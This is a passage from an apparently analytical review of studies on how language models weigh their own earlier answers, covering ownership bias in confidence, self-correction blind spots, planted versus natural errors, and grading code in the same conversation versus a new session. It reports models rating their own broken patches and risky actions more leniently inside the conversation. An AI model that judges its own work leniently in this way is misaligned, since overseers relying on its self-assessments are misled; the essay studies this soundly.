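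Whether the challenge includes another answer does seem to matter. *Not One Belief* followed 81 wrong answers that Qwen 2.5 7B had kept when asked a second time. Further re-asking corrected two of them and asking in a new chat corrected none, but supplying the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. The new chat didn't contain the earlier answer, so the model was repeating these errors for lack of knowledge, and removing a choice-supportive bias would not have helped.

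### The same answer in the user's turn

In the latitude study, a sentence in the prompt removed the effect of a visible answer. Moving an answer to a different turn of the conversation can also change its apparent author. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested this with six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The study used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and placed each of the four options in turn either under the assistant label or inside the user's message. The model then rated how likely that option was to be correct.

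Confidence was higher in the assistant's turn for every model and every way of asking. The table gives averages over the six models. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and the truth (1 for a correct option, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better.

| How the model reports confidence | Extra confidence in the assistant's turn | Extra ECE in the assistant's turn | Brier score, assistant's turn | Brier score, user's turn |
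|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 9.8 points | 0.297 | 0.208 |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 17.9 points | 0.547 | 0.352 |
| Phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 26.1 points | 0.433 | 0.181 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. The model would have chosen at most one of the four options itself, so the bias comes from the label on the text and doesn't require the model to have chosen the answer. GPT-5.2 also showed the bias, with gaps of 7.6 to 22.2 points.

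The paper describes the two prompts as differing only in where the answer appears, but they also differ in wording and number of turns. The assistant version has three turns and ends with a question about "your answer". The user version has one turn, introduces "a multiple-choice question (with answer)" and asks about "the answer". An extra turn can raise confidence by itself. In a guessing game in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026), P(True) rose by 5.64 points on average after a hint with no useful information, although the rise was significant in only two of four comparisons. The extra turns could therefore explain part of the 15.8-point gap in P(True), but probably not all of it.

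The prompt's wording also weakens one of the paper's arguments. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reason that a model inclined to flatter users would be more confident in an answer from the user's turn, and they found the opposite. But the user in their prompt never endorses the answer, so a model inclined to flatter would have no reason to be more confident in it.

### Does the user's turn give better confidence?

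Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as user input when asking for its confidence, because this improves both ECE and the Brier score. But in their test, almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved these scores, because average confidence was far too high. Each model rated all four options, only one of which was correct, so the ideal average was 25%. The actual average was between about 50% and 79%, depending on the method, when the answer was in the assistant's turn, and between about 34% and 61% when it was in the user's turn.

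The ECE figures fit this explanation. As long as a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, each one-point drop in confidence lowers its ECE by one point. With percentages, confidence fell by 18.1 points and ECE by 17.9. With phrases, confidence fell by 26.8 points and ECE by 26.1.

Like a flat 39% on the riddle answers, a flat 25% on every option would give an ECE of about zero without separating right options from wrong ones. The Brier score would be

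0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

This beats the average score in the user's turn for P(True) and for percentages, and it almost matches the score for phrases.

Some models did much better than this. With phrases, both Qwen models had Brier scores of about 0.06 in the user's turn, which is possible only if their ratings separate right options from wrong ones. In the assistant's turn they scored between 0.47 and 0.50. This difference doesn't prove that the models separated the options better in the user's turn. For example, if a model gave right options 100% and wrong ones 80%, then lowered only the wrong ones to 20%, its Brier score would fall from 0.48 to 0.03, but it would have ranked the options perfectly both times. AUROC would show whether the ranking improved, but the paper doesn't report it.

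The paper's plot of individual ratings shows a group of wrong options that got close to 0% in the user's turn and as much as 60% in the assistant's turn. For these options, the user's turn seems to have made errors easier to identify. Over the whole plot, however, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues saw no clear difference between the ratings of right and wrong options.

Their tests with open-ended questions give better evidence, because the model rated a single answer and the share of wrong answers was not fixed at three in four. On grade-school mathematics, common misconceptions and an open-ended version of MMLU, average ECE was still 6 to 18 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn. Moving the answer out of that turn therefore reduces overconfidence outside the four-option test as well. It remains unclear whether this makes a model better at telling its right answers from its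 wrong ones, which matters more to a user deciding which answers to trust.

### Arguments credited to the model itself

*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an argument against a model's answer becomes more persuasive when the model is told that it wrote the argument too. It shouldn't if models simply prefer whatever they said first. The study used seven models and 2,052 MMLU questions. The researchers first instructed a model to argue for a wrong option in one to ten sentences, without hedging. In a new session, the same model answered the question normally. If it was right, the next user message presented the argument and asked for the correct answer again.

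In one version, the message said only that "this reasoning supports another choice". Models then abandoned 48.7% of their correct answers on average, with rates from 17.5% for Qwen3.5 35B to 97.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Seeing their first answer therefore often did little to stop models from switching when they were given reasoning for another one.

The other version added a note that the model had produced the reasoning in an earlier session, when asked the same question. With the note, every model changed its answer more often, and the average rate rose by 7.1 points. The rate rose from 64.3% to 83.0% for Qwen3.5 4B and from 23.4% to 30.4% for GPT-5.1. It rose by less than a point for Gemma 4 26B, and Llama 3.1 8B's rate was already close to the maximum.

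The note was misleading, because the model had written the argument on instruction and hadn't reached that conclusion when asked the question. If the note had been true, it would have been a good reason for doubt, since a model that gave a different answer earlier should be less sure of its current one. Some of the extra changes may therefore be a sensible response to false information.

It is also unclear whether the word "you" caused the effect. Nikeghbal and colleagues didn't test a note that credited the argument to a different model, and naming any source might have made it more persuasive. They did test arguments written by other models, but without telling the model where they came from. On average these were about as effective as the model's own, changing 48.6% of answers compared with 50.2%. Telling the model that it had written an argument had a more consistent effect than whether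 it had actually written it.

The study also kept only questions that the model had answered correctly, so every change of answer was a mistake. It therefore did not measure whether the model changed its wrong answers just as readily.

### Seeing many earlier answers

Seeing its earlier answers can also make a model less likely to repeat them. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked eight models the same question 30 times in separate sessions, then 30 times in one conversation where each model could see its previous answers. When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o chose 7 about 70% of the time in separate sessions, but chose each digit about 10% of the time in a single conversation.

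When asked to choose at random among four options, GPT-4o gave its favourite answer 77% of the time without seeing its earlier answers, and 29% of the time when it could see them. Seeing them let it balance the options, as the task required. For questions about its preferences, the favourite's share fell less, from 89% to 68%, and on easy factual questions it barely changed.

Hard factual questions, such as asking for the 50th decimal digit of pi, come closest to testing self-evaluation. On these questions, the share of GPT-4o's most common answer fell from 68% to 39% when it could see its earlier answers. Vo and colleagues suggest that the model reconsiders and its answers then reflect its actual knowledge. But guessing would also spread the answers more evenly, so the drop doesn't show that they became more accurate.

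Even if the model is only guessing, the change can help to identify doubtful answers. Vo and colleagues define a score for each answer a:

B-score(a) = share of a in separate sessions − share of a in one conversation.

A high score means that the model favours an answer when asked afresh but drops it after seeing how often it has given that answer. Adding this score to other checks, such as stated confidence, made decisions about which answers to accept 9.3 points more accurate on Vo and colleagues' own 27 questions with a testable standard. On established tests, they report a gain of 2.9 points in one part of the paper and 4.8 in another. They also chose the cut-off values that gave the highest accuracy, which probably makes the gains look larger than they would be on new questions. The method also requires the model to generate 60 answers in order to check one.

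GPT-4o's behaviour in this study seems to contradict its behaviour in the latitude study. It switched freely between answers when Vo and colleagues repeated a hard question, but it changed only 0.7% of its visible latitude answers after neutral advice. This may be because the second prompt in the latitude study introduced an adviser, which gave the model a reason for being asked again, while a question repeated without explanation may suggest that the last answer was unsatisfactory. Vo and colleagues attribute the change to the visible answers because the wording of the question stayed the same, but to be sure, they would need to repeat the question 30 times with the earlier answers hidden.

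### An explanation that could fit all four results

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues suggest that a model treats its visible answer as a stand-in for the evidence that led to it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues similarly propose that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that there was good reason to give it. On both accounts, a model becomes more confident in an option when text that appears to be its own supports that option.

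This would explain why confidence rose when Gemma saw its own latitude, and why crediting the same latitude to another model removed the effect. It would also explain why options get higher ratings when they appear in the assistant's turn, even options the model would never have chosen. When a note credits the model with an argument for a different option, that option gets the extra weight and the model switches more often, which wouldn't be expected if the model simply tended to stick with its first answer.

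The B-score results fit this explanation less well. Once a model has given several different answers in a conversation, its earlier answers no longer all support one option, so the boost to its confidence should weaken. But that can't explain why the model changed its first answer. Explaining that also requires the pressure of being asked the same question again or, for random choices, an instruction that calls for variety.

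The four studies used different models and tasks, and none of them tested this explanation directly. A direct test could give a model the same argument with three different notes, crediting it to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. If the explanation is right, the model should switch answers most often when an opposing argument is credited to itself, and gain the most confidence when a supporting argument is. It should also miss errors in its own turn that it would correct in a user's, and rate its code higher in the conversation where it wrote the code than in a new session.

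## Why models correct an error from others but miss it in their own turn

If a model gives extra weight to text in its own turn, it should correct fewer errors there than in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by putting the same error in both places. In one example, the user's message asked what 1 + 1 is and continued with "The answer is 3", and the model replied that the answer is 2. When Tsui instead put "The answer is 3" under the assistant label and let the model continue, the model ended its turn without correcting the error.

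### Measuring the blind spot

Tsui counts how often a model reaches the right final answer despite the planted error, and calls the shortfall in its own turn a self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − A(own) / A(user).

A(own) is the model's accuracy when the error is in its own turn, and A(user) is its accuracy when the error is in the user's message. The blind spot is 0 if the model recovers equally often in both cases, and 1 if it recovers only from the user's errors.

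On trivial questions like 1 + 1, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% of the time when it was in its own turn. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, was 1 − 0.427 / 0.997 = 57%. Sonnet could answer these questions, so lack of knowledge can't explain the drop.

The blind spot is measured as a relative drop in accuracy, so a large value can describe a small absolute drop. On a harder set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B was right 18.1% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 2.0% when it was in the model's own turn. That is a blind spot of 89%, but a difference of only 16 percentage points.

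The main test covered 14 open models that either had no reasoning training or had their reasoning mode switched off. It used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 grade-school mathematics problems with a mistake inserted by GPT-4.1, and 448 harder problems with solutions containing real errors by other models. The blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table shows the average share of correct final answers, including a variant in which Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error.

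| Questions | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's turn | Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Individual models varied widely around the averages. Llama 4 Scout recovered from a trivial error in its own turn 97.6% of the time, while Qwen3 14B did so only 0.4% of the time. Four of the models also had an average blind spot of 62.8% on puzzles about logical deduction and tracking objects.

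Tsui also tested two closed models. Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average blind spot of 52.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had an average of 41.4%. Outside researchers can't repeat the test on newer Claude models because those models don't accept a half-written reply.

Moving the error between the user's message and the model's own turn changes what the model has to do next, as well as who appears to have made the error. After a user's message, the model has to write a new reply, and a reply to "The answer is 3" will naturally address whether that is true. In its own turn, the answer looks complete and nobody has asked for a check, so the model can stop. Tsui acknowledges that the role label and the position in the conversation change together, and makes no claim about authorship. Some of the 64.5% may therefore come from a tendency to stop after giving an answer.

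### "Wait" and the training data

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. "But" and "However" also raised accuracy on the grade-school problems, from 18.3% to about 61% and 60% respectively. These words make it hard for the model to stop, and they usually introduce an objection. Because every test case contained an error, the experiment doesn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

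Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to turn a text predictor into a chat assistant. People who write or rate these examples prefer polished answers, so the examples rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction. In five common collections, the median example contained none of the words that Tsui counted as signs of correction, such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm". In two large collections of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170. These counts exaggerate the difference in actual corrections, because reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary replies and "but" has many uses.

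Tsui found better evidence in a training experiment. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76.0% on average. When the error was in the model's own turn, its accuracy rose from 13.6% to 61.9% on the trivial questions and from 1.9% to 36.3% on the grade-school problems. Over 98% of the traces came from outside mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of rechecking.

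The 76% figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because the training also made the model worse at correcting users on two of the three sets. On the grade-school problems, A(user) fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which lowers the blind spot even if nothing else changes. With the old A(user), the blind spot on those problems would have been 44% instead of 35%, still far below the original 97%.

The Qwen3 models complicate the explanation because they can answer with or without a reasoning trace. When the error was in its own turn, Qwen3 14B averaged 84.3% accuracy across the three sets with reasoning on and 11.7% with it off, even though the network and its training were the same. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised accuracy to 86.8%. Training on corrections evidently isn't enough if the model has learned to make them only in one kind of reply.

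### Changing the label inside the model

Tsui also tried to change how a model processes an error without changing the text. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each planted error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in a user's message. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction that represents whose turn the error is in. Subtracting this direction should make the later layers process an error in the model's turn more like one in a user's message.

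Steering the models along this direction partly closed the gap. On the grade-school problems, the strongest setting raised Llama's accuracy with the error in its own turn from 1.9% to 31.4%, compared with 65.2% when the error was in the user's message. Qwen's rose from 19.0% to 60.8%, compared with 89.5%. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect on these problems. A direction taken from the grade-school problems also helped Llama on the other two sets, so it doesn't depend on the content of one kind of question. On the trivial questions, though, the strongest setting worked less well than a weaker one, and Llama sometimes wrote an assistant marker before correcting itself, as if its own text had become a message to answer.

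"Wait" corrected more errors than the steering did but hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it must work mainly in some other way.

### Errors the models made themselves

All these figures come from planted errors. Tsui also took wrong answers that three small models had given on their own and put each model's errors into a user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and question set. For factual errors, the rate was 5.3% for Qwen2.5 7B and 10.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

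The blind-spot formula is useless here because the model left all of these errors in place. A(own) is therefore zero by definition, and the formula gives 100% whether the model corrects 5% or 95% of the answers when they are presented as coming from outside. Tsui treats the recovery rate as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. Even that may be slightly too high, since a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck.

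Qwen2.5 7B recovered from 89.5% of the errors planted in grade-school problems when they appeared in a user's message, but from only 6.4% of its own mathematical errors. Problem difficulty explains part of this gap. When Tsui left out the two hardest sources of problems, the model recovered from 12.5% of its own errors.

Much of the remaining gap comes from how the errors are selected. A researcher can plant an error in a question the model would normally answer correctly, so the model needs only to detect the error and give its usual answer. A model's own errors come from questions it has just answered incorrectly, and they tend to be the wrong answers it rates most plausible, as Gemma's trivia errors probably were.

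In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) worked hard to make planted errors realistic, but the gap remained large. They trained three small models on worked multiplications and sudoku puzzles, some of which contained a planted mistake, an admission of the mistake and the correct step. For multiplication, their generator could reproduce at least 95% of the models' natural errors digit for digit.

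The models learned to catch planted errors but mostly missed natural ones, which came from versions of the same models trained only on correct solutions. Qwen's recognition rate in sudoku fell from 94% for planted errors to 8% for natural ones, and Gemma's in multiplication fell from 83% to 20%. Qwen recognised 78% of natural multiplication errors but corrected only 40%, and when it failed to correct one, it often repeated the original mistake. A natural error occurs at a step where the model tends to make it, and the model still has that tendency when it checks the step.

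*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports a similar gap for database queries. Checks by a model judge led the system to withhold 70% to 90% of answers with planted errors, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had actually produced. The first range is inflated because the system had already withheld at least a third of the same answers before anyone planted errors in them.

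Planted-error figures overstate how many mistakes a change of presentation would fix, but they may understate how firmly a model sticks to its own text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it concentrates it on a few. Chat models had lower entropy when they read their own replies than when they read other models' replies to the same questions, and the assistant label lowered it further. A model may therefore be less likely to abandon an error it wrote than one a researcher placed in its turn.

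### One claim under different labels

Unlike Tsui's models, the models in *The Self-Correction Illusion* were told to look for errors. The researchers let a model reason through a problem, then inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, as another of its own thoughts. They kept only the problems on which the model continued for two turns without rejecting the claim. Then they told it to check its reasoning and explicitly identify any wrong intermediate result.

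In the baseline, the claim appeared only among the model's thoughts. In the other four versions, the model also got an identical second copy, which came from one of these sources:

- a user's message
- a user's message that began with "Wait"
- the output of a calculator
- a system message, inside a tag that read "memory".

Each of the 12 combinations of model and task used 30 problems. In 10 of them, at least one version significantly raised the share of wrong claims that the model explicitly rejected, and the best version raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points. These gains are high partly because they reflect only the best of four versions for each combination. For Llama 3.3 70B on mathematics, the memory tag raised the share by 86.7 points, but the calculator label by only 3.3. GPT-4o gained up to 50 points and Claude Sonnet 4 up to 40.

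Starting the user's message with "Wait" made little difference, and the paper concludes that the role matters more than the word. But this doesn't test Tsui's result, because Tsui put "Wait" in the model's own turn, after the error, where it forces the model to continue.

### Is it the role or the wrapping?

A second copy of the claim differs from the first in that it has a boundary around it, comes last, and may have a new role label or a descriptive tag. The researchers varied these features for Qwen2.5 72B on 30 math problems, so each problem counts for 3.3 percentage points.

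| How the second copy appears | Wrong claims explicitly rejected |
|---|---|
| No second copy | 16.7% |
| Inside the model's own thoughts | 23.3% |
| System message with a nonsense tag | 30.0% |
| Plain brackets | 33.3% |
| After the word "NOTE" | 36.7% |
| Generic tag with no role label | 40.0% |
| User's message | 43.3% |
| Calculator output | 43.3% |
| System message with a "note" tag | 50.0% |
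| System message with a "memory" tag | 70.0% |

Repetition alone had little effect. A second copy inside the model's own thoughts raised the rate by 6.7 points, which was not statistically significant, while plain brackets doubled the baseline rate.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* credits the system role for the rise in the correction rate from 40% with a generic tag to 70% with the memory tag. But that comparison changes both the role and the tag's meaning. With the same system role and a nonsense tag, the rate was 30%, no better than with plain brackets. The user's message gave 43.3%, barely better than the generic tag. For this model and task, the role label alone seems to explain little of the improvement. Testing the memory tag without the system role would show whether the tag needs that role to have its effect.

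The researchers also replaced the audit instruction with a warning that Qwen's previous thoughts might contain errors, and the rate fell to 3.3%. The rate was zero with a warning about its arithmetic and 23.3% with a request to restate and verify its intermediate results. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers scored whether the model named the error, which the usual instruction asks for and a general warning doesn't. Still, a general warning didn't help in *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) either. That paper tested dialogues about videos, and accuracy went from 58.0% to 54.7% when a model was told to ignore its earlier answers.

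The size of the effect also depends on how the audit instruction is worded. The memory tag raised Qwen's rate by 53.3 points with the original wording and by between 6.7 and 40 points with four other wordings.

### Naming the error and getting the answer right

The models explicitly corrected the error much more often, but their final answers hardly improved, because they had often recovered without saying so. When the wrong claim appeared only in its thoughts, Qwen explicitly rejected it in 16.7% of cases but still gave the right final answer in 76.7%. With the memory tag, it explicitly rejected the claim in 70.0% of cases and gave the right final answer in 80.0%.

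Llama 3.3 70B shows the split between naming the error and answering correctly even more clearly. With the memory tag, it named the error in 86.7% of cases and answered correctly in 56.7%, down from 70.0% in the baseline. With the calculator label, it named the error in 3.3% and answered correctly in 86.7%. None of the changes in final-answer accuracy was statistically significant, though 30 problems are too few to rule out a moderate gain or loss.

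Relabelling did little in these tests for someone who only wants the right answer, though an explicit correction is valuable in itself to someone who needs a log of what went wrong.

This seems to conflict with Tsui's results, where moving an error changed the final answer much more often. One reason may be that the audit instruction prompted the models to recompute. Their context also contained their own reasoning from before the researchers inserted the error, which would have made silent recovery easier.

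Another experiment in *The Self-Correction Illusion* comes closer to Tsui's pattern. It used a more neutral prompt and problems that Qwen had solved correctly. Qwen adopted a wrong claim as its final answer about 83% of the time when the claim appeared among its own thoughts, and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside. When one sentence in the prompt told Qwen to treat the memory as true and not to verify it, the rate rose from 3.3% to 70%.

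### Models with reasoning training

Models trained to reason at length before answering gained less from relabelling, mainly because they already rejected more errors without it. The open model gpt-oss-20B rejected 76.7% of the wrong claims in the baseline, and no label improved that significantly. DeepSeek-R1 rejected all of them under every label, in a small test of 57 trials. Qwen3 30B was an exception. The memory tag raised its rate from 53.3% to 83.3%, though the other three versions had almost no effect. Tsui likewise found small or negative blind spots in reasoning models.

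These models are still often misled by errors in their own turn. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) planted bad reasoning in the traces of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Some of it solved the right question incorrectly, and some of it addressed a different question. The larger models almost always recognised the irrelevant reasoning when asked about it directly. But when the same text was planted in their own traces, they tended to continue from it, and accuracy fell by up to 92% of its original level.

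Telling the models to spot and correct mistakes had almost no effect. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after wrong reasoning helped more, but the models still reached only about half the accuracy they had when working from scratch. Tsui found that two models from the same family recovered much better, possibly because Tsui used shorter planted solutions and easier questions.

Yang and colleagues also read 30 cases where the 70-billion-parameter model failed after irrelevant reasoning. In 29 of them, the model stopped to reconsider but only rechecked details of the wrong problem. Words like "wait" are therefore a poor measure of whether a model is correcting itself, which is another reason to be cautious about counting them in training data.

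Reasoning training helps models recover from errors that arise naturally, but the benefit varies by task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recovered from their own failures two to three times as often as ordinary chat models on tasks that reward step-by-step work. Even so, they recovered from only 23.0% of their failures on a set of visual puzzles. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reading, the ordinary models recovered more often.

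### Weighing the explanations

The two main studies offer three explanations: models lack practice at correcting themselves, they use the role label to decide whether to check a claim, or they can't treat a passage of their own reasoning as a separate claim to reject. *The Self-Correction Illusion* favors the last explanation and calls the missing ability "addressability".

Lack of practice is the best-supported explanation, because training on corrections changed the behaviour and carried over to new subjects. Work on entropy also suggests that training creates differences between roles. G. and Lindsey compared successive versions of the open model OLMo 3 32B and found that the original text predictor was no more certain when reading its own text. After the first stage of chat training, the model was more certain when reading its own text, but only under the assistant label. The kind of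 practice matters, though, because Wu and colleagues gave models plenty of practice with planted errors and it largely failed to carry over to natural ones. Tsui's 76% reduction is also for planted errors only.

The steering experiment shows that a model's internal record of who is speaking affects whether it corrects an error. But the nonsense tag and Llama's calculator results show that an outside label alone isn't enough. The label probably works as a cue for habits learned in training, such as answering a user's claim or stopping after its own answer, which makes it more a part of the first explanation than an alternative to it.

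Addressability fits the finding that plain brackets helped and general warnings didn't. It fits less well with the finding that repeating the copy inside the model's own thoughts helped little, even though that copy was also a separate passage. The evidence is somewhat circular, because the study measured success by whether the model named the claim. Addressability also can't explain most of the blind spot Tsui reported, since a model could have reached the right answer there without naming anything.

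Which of these explanations is right may matter less than it seems for a model's own mistakes. The small models that Tsui tested failed to correct about nine in ten of these mistakes even when they appeared in a user's message, where the models had practice objecting and the label marked the text as the user's.

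## Grading in a fresh context compared with grading in the same conversation

Grading an answer in a new session removes the rest of the conversation from the model's context, which changing the answer's label does not do. If the earlier conversation makes a model lenient towards its own work, the same model should grade more accurately in a new session.

Few studies have made this comparison directly. Khullar and colleagues had models rate code they had just written, and Song had Claude look for errors in documents. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) offered models correct fixes to their own drafts. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested a related idea, letting a model consult a copy of itself that can't see part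 of the prompt.

| Study and task | What the grader saw in the conversation | What the comparison grader saw | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khullar and colleagues: rate a code patch | The exchange in which it wrote the patch | The bug report and the patch, in a new session | Broken code got higher ratings in the conversation | The baseline figure may come from a different model |
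| Khullar and colleagues: rate multiple-choice options | Its choice, presented as its own | Its choice, not presented as its own | The chosen option gained the most | Small, uneven effect, and no new session |
| Song: list the errors in a document | The session that produced the document | The document only | No significant gain over one same-session review | Unverified records and planted errors |
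| Guey and Bougault: accept or reject a correct fix | The conversation in which it wrote the draft | The task, the draft and the fix | No detectable difference | The fresh grader was a different model |
| Christian and Mazor: decide a case fairly | An irrelevant fact and an instruction to ignore it | The case without that fact | Instructions mostly failed, but the copy's answer helped | No model graded its own answers |

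### Rating code inside and outside the conversation

Khullar and colleagues used SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues in public software projects. They picked issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that plausible but wrong patches would be common. Each model wrote a patch and rated its correctness on a ten-point scale. The project's own tests then showed whether the patch worked.

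The model's ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 when it rated the patch in a new session, which was the baseline. This fell to 0.92 when it rated the patch in a later turn, and to 0.89 when it did so in the same reply. The model therefore rated a broken patch above a working one in about 1% of pairs in a new session, 8% in a later turn and 11% in the same reply, counting each tie as half.

The AUROC fell because the conversation raised ratings of broken patches more than ratings of working ones. An equal increase in every rating would have left it unchanged. The experiments that moved an answer between the assistant's turn and the user's did not show whether the change in setting affects how well a model tells right answers from wrong ones, but in the code experiment it apparently made the model worse at this.

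It is less clear who did the grading at baseline. Khullar and colleagues give 0.99 in one passage for models rating their own code in a new session, and in another for Claude Sonnet 4 rating another model's code inside the conversation. The accompanying plot compares GPT-5's ratings of its own code with Claude Sonnet 4's ratings of GPT-5's code. In a post about the paper, they again give 0.99 for code by another model. That account includes a figure for grading another model's code in the same reply, although elsewhere in the paper they rule out presenting such results.

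Both accounts could be true. But if Claude is the only grader with a 0.99, some of the drop to 0.89 may come from comparing two different graders.

Other results in the paper suggest that the conversation matters in either case. Both graders gave GPT-5's broken code similar baseline ratings, and GPT-5's ratings rose inside the conversation. Khullar and colleagues also compared each grader with its own baseline, which removes differences in strictness. Ratings rose most when a model graded its own patches, and much less, often not at all, when the same prompts presented another model's patch as the grader's own. In new sessions, Khullar and colleagues found little sign that models favoured their own code.

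The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect better than its size. An AUROC of 0.99 looks high for a grader that only reads the code. A reader of the post pointed out that almost all the other models rated GPT-5's patches lower than those from GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model. Graders that could tell working patches from broken ones almost perfectly should usually rate the stronger model's patches higher.

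Models also generally rated their own actions as less risky in the same conversation than in a new session.

### Telling the grader who wrote the text

Telling the grader who wrote a patch had little effect. When Khullar and colleagues showed models insecure patches in new sessions, a model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point out of ten, whether the prompt credited the patch to the grader, to another model or to nobody. Most of the benefit in this test came from removing the conversation, so also hiding the author's name would have added little.

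*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7. The models wrote no stories, so a grader couldn't recognise its own style.

Without labels, the models showed no overall preference for their own selections after the analysis adjusted for quality and excluded two judges. Each of those judges had used just two adjacent scores for at least 81% of its ratings. Selections labeled "your own selection" scored about 0.4 points higher on average than selections credited to another language model. All ten models showed this gap, and it was the same regardless of who had actually made the selection.

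The two findings differ less than they seem to. A shift of 0.4 points is about 7% of the distance from 1 to 7, while half a point is 5% of a ten-point range. Both are small, and Khullar and colleagues call their effect weak because the conversation had a much larger effect. The quality of a story idea is also more subjective than the security of a patch, so a label can probably influence its score more.

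Showing a model which reasoning is its own doesn't always lead it to give itself higher scores. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, a 2026 study of how models judge business risk, reports that GPT-5.1 scored its own reasoning 0.33 points below the other judges' consensus when names were shown and 0.30 below when they were hidden. Claude 4.5 also scored itself below the consensus, by 0.31 points with names and 0.16 without.

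### Longer reasoning and multiple-choice questions

Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could use before it rated the risk of its own code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce its bias toward leniency. They suggest that where the bias did weaken, the longer reasoning may have made the interaction look less like the one in which the model wrote the code.

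Their multiple-choice experiment tested for the same bias in simpler answers. A model rated every option, chose one and then rated all of them again. If seeing any highlighted option raises its rating, the increase should be equally large for options the model didn't choose, whereas a bias towards its own choice should raise the chosen option more. The questions included 1,200 from MMLU and 1,000 invented ones with no correct answer, so knowledge could not justify a higher rating on the invented ones.

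Models rated their chosen option higher, but the effect was weaker and less consistent across models than in the code experiment. This experiment also provides little evidence about grading in new sessions, because the model's choice was always in its context. Even in the baseline, the model chose an option and rated it again in one response. The other versions presented the choice as the model's own, either in the same response or in a later turn.

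### Reviewing documents in a new session

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write and review ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Each of the 30 contained five planted errors, 150 in total. For example, a function for counting business days treated Saturday as a working day.

The reviewer had to list the errors, so Song scored each review on two rates. Precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that it finds. F1 combines them:

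F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If there are five planted errors and a reviewer reports four problems, two of which match planted errors, its precision is 50%, its recall is 40% and its F1 is 44%. Reporting many false alarms lowers F1 even if the reviewer also finds every planted error.

Song ran each type of review three times on every document. The table gives the average F1 from the corrected second version of the paper.

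| Reviewer | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session, document only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 25.7% | 28.6% | Excluded (19.4%) | 27.1% |
| New session, document and original request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% |

The review in the new session scored 1.5 points higher than a single review in the original session, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time (p = 0.26). Both reviews found about 1.4 of the five errors in each document. The new session produced fewer false alarms, with 4.5 findings per document instead of 5.6.

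The first version of the paper made much stronger claims. It tested only run 1, in which the new session was well ahead, and stated that the same ranking held in all three runs, but the new session came first only in run 1. Song withdrew the claim about the ranking, along with the claims that a new session beats a single same-session review and that its advantage holds for particular kinds of document and error. The second version also removes figures that the first wrongly attributed to Tsui's study of the self-correction blind spot.

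Song excluded the third same-session run after checking the records. In that run, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song could not confirm that they were the reviewer's unedited output. Including the run would make the gap over a single same-session review statistically significant (p = 0.043).

The remaining records are not much more reliable. A host session copied the reviews into structured files without keeping the raw output, and Song calls the other runs unverified rather than clean. Song also says all the reviews ran through a tool that starts independent sessions with no carry-over, which is hard to reconcile with a same-session reviewer that has the full history.

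### What else changed between the sessions

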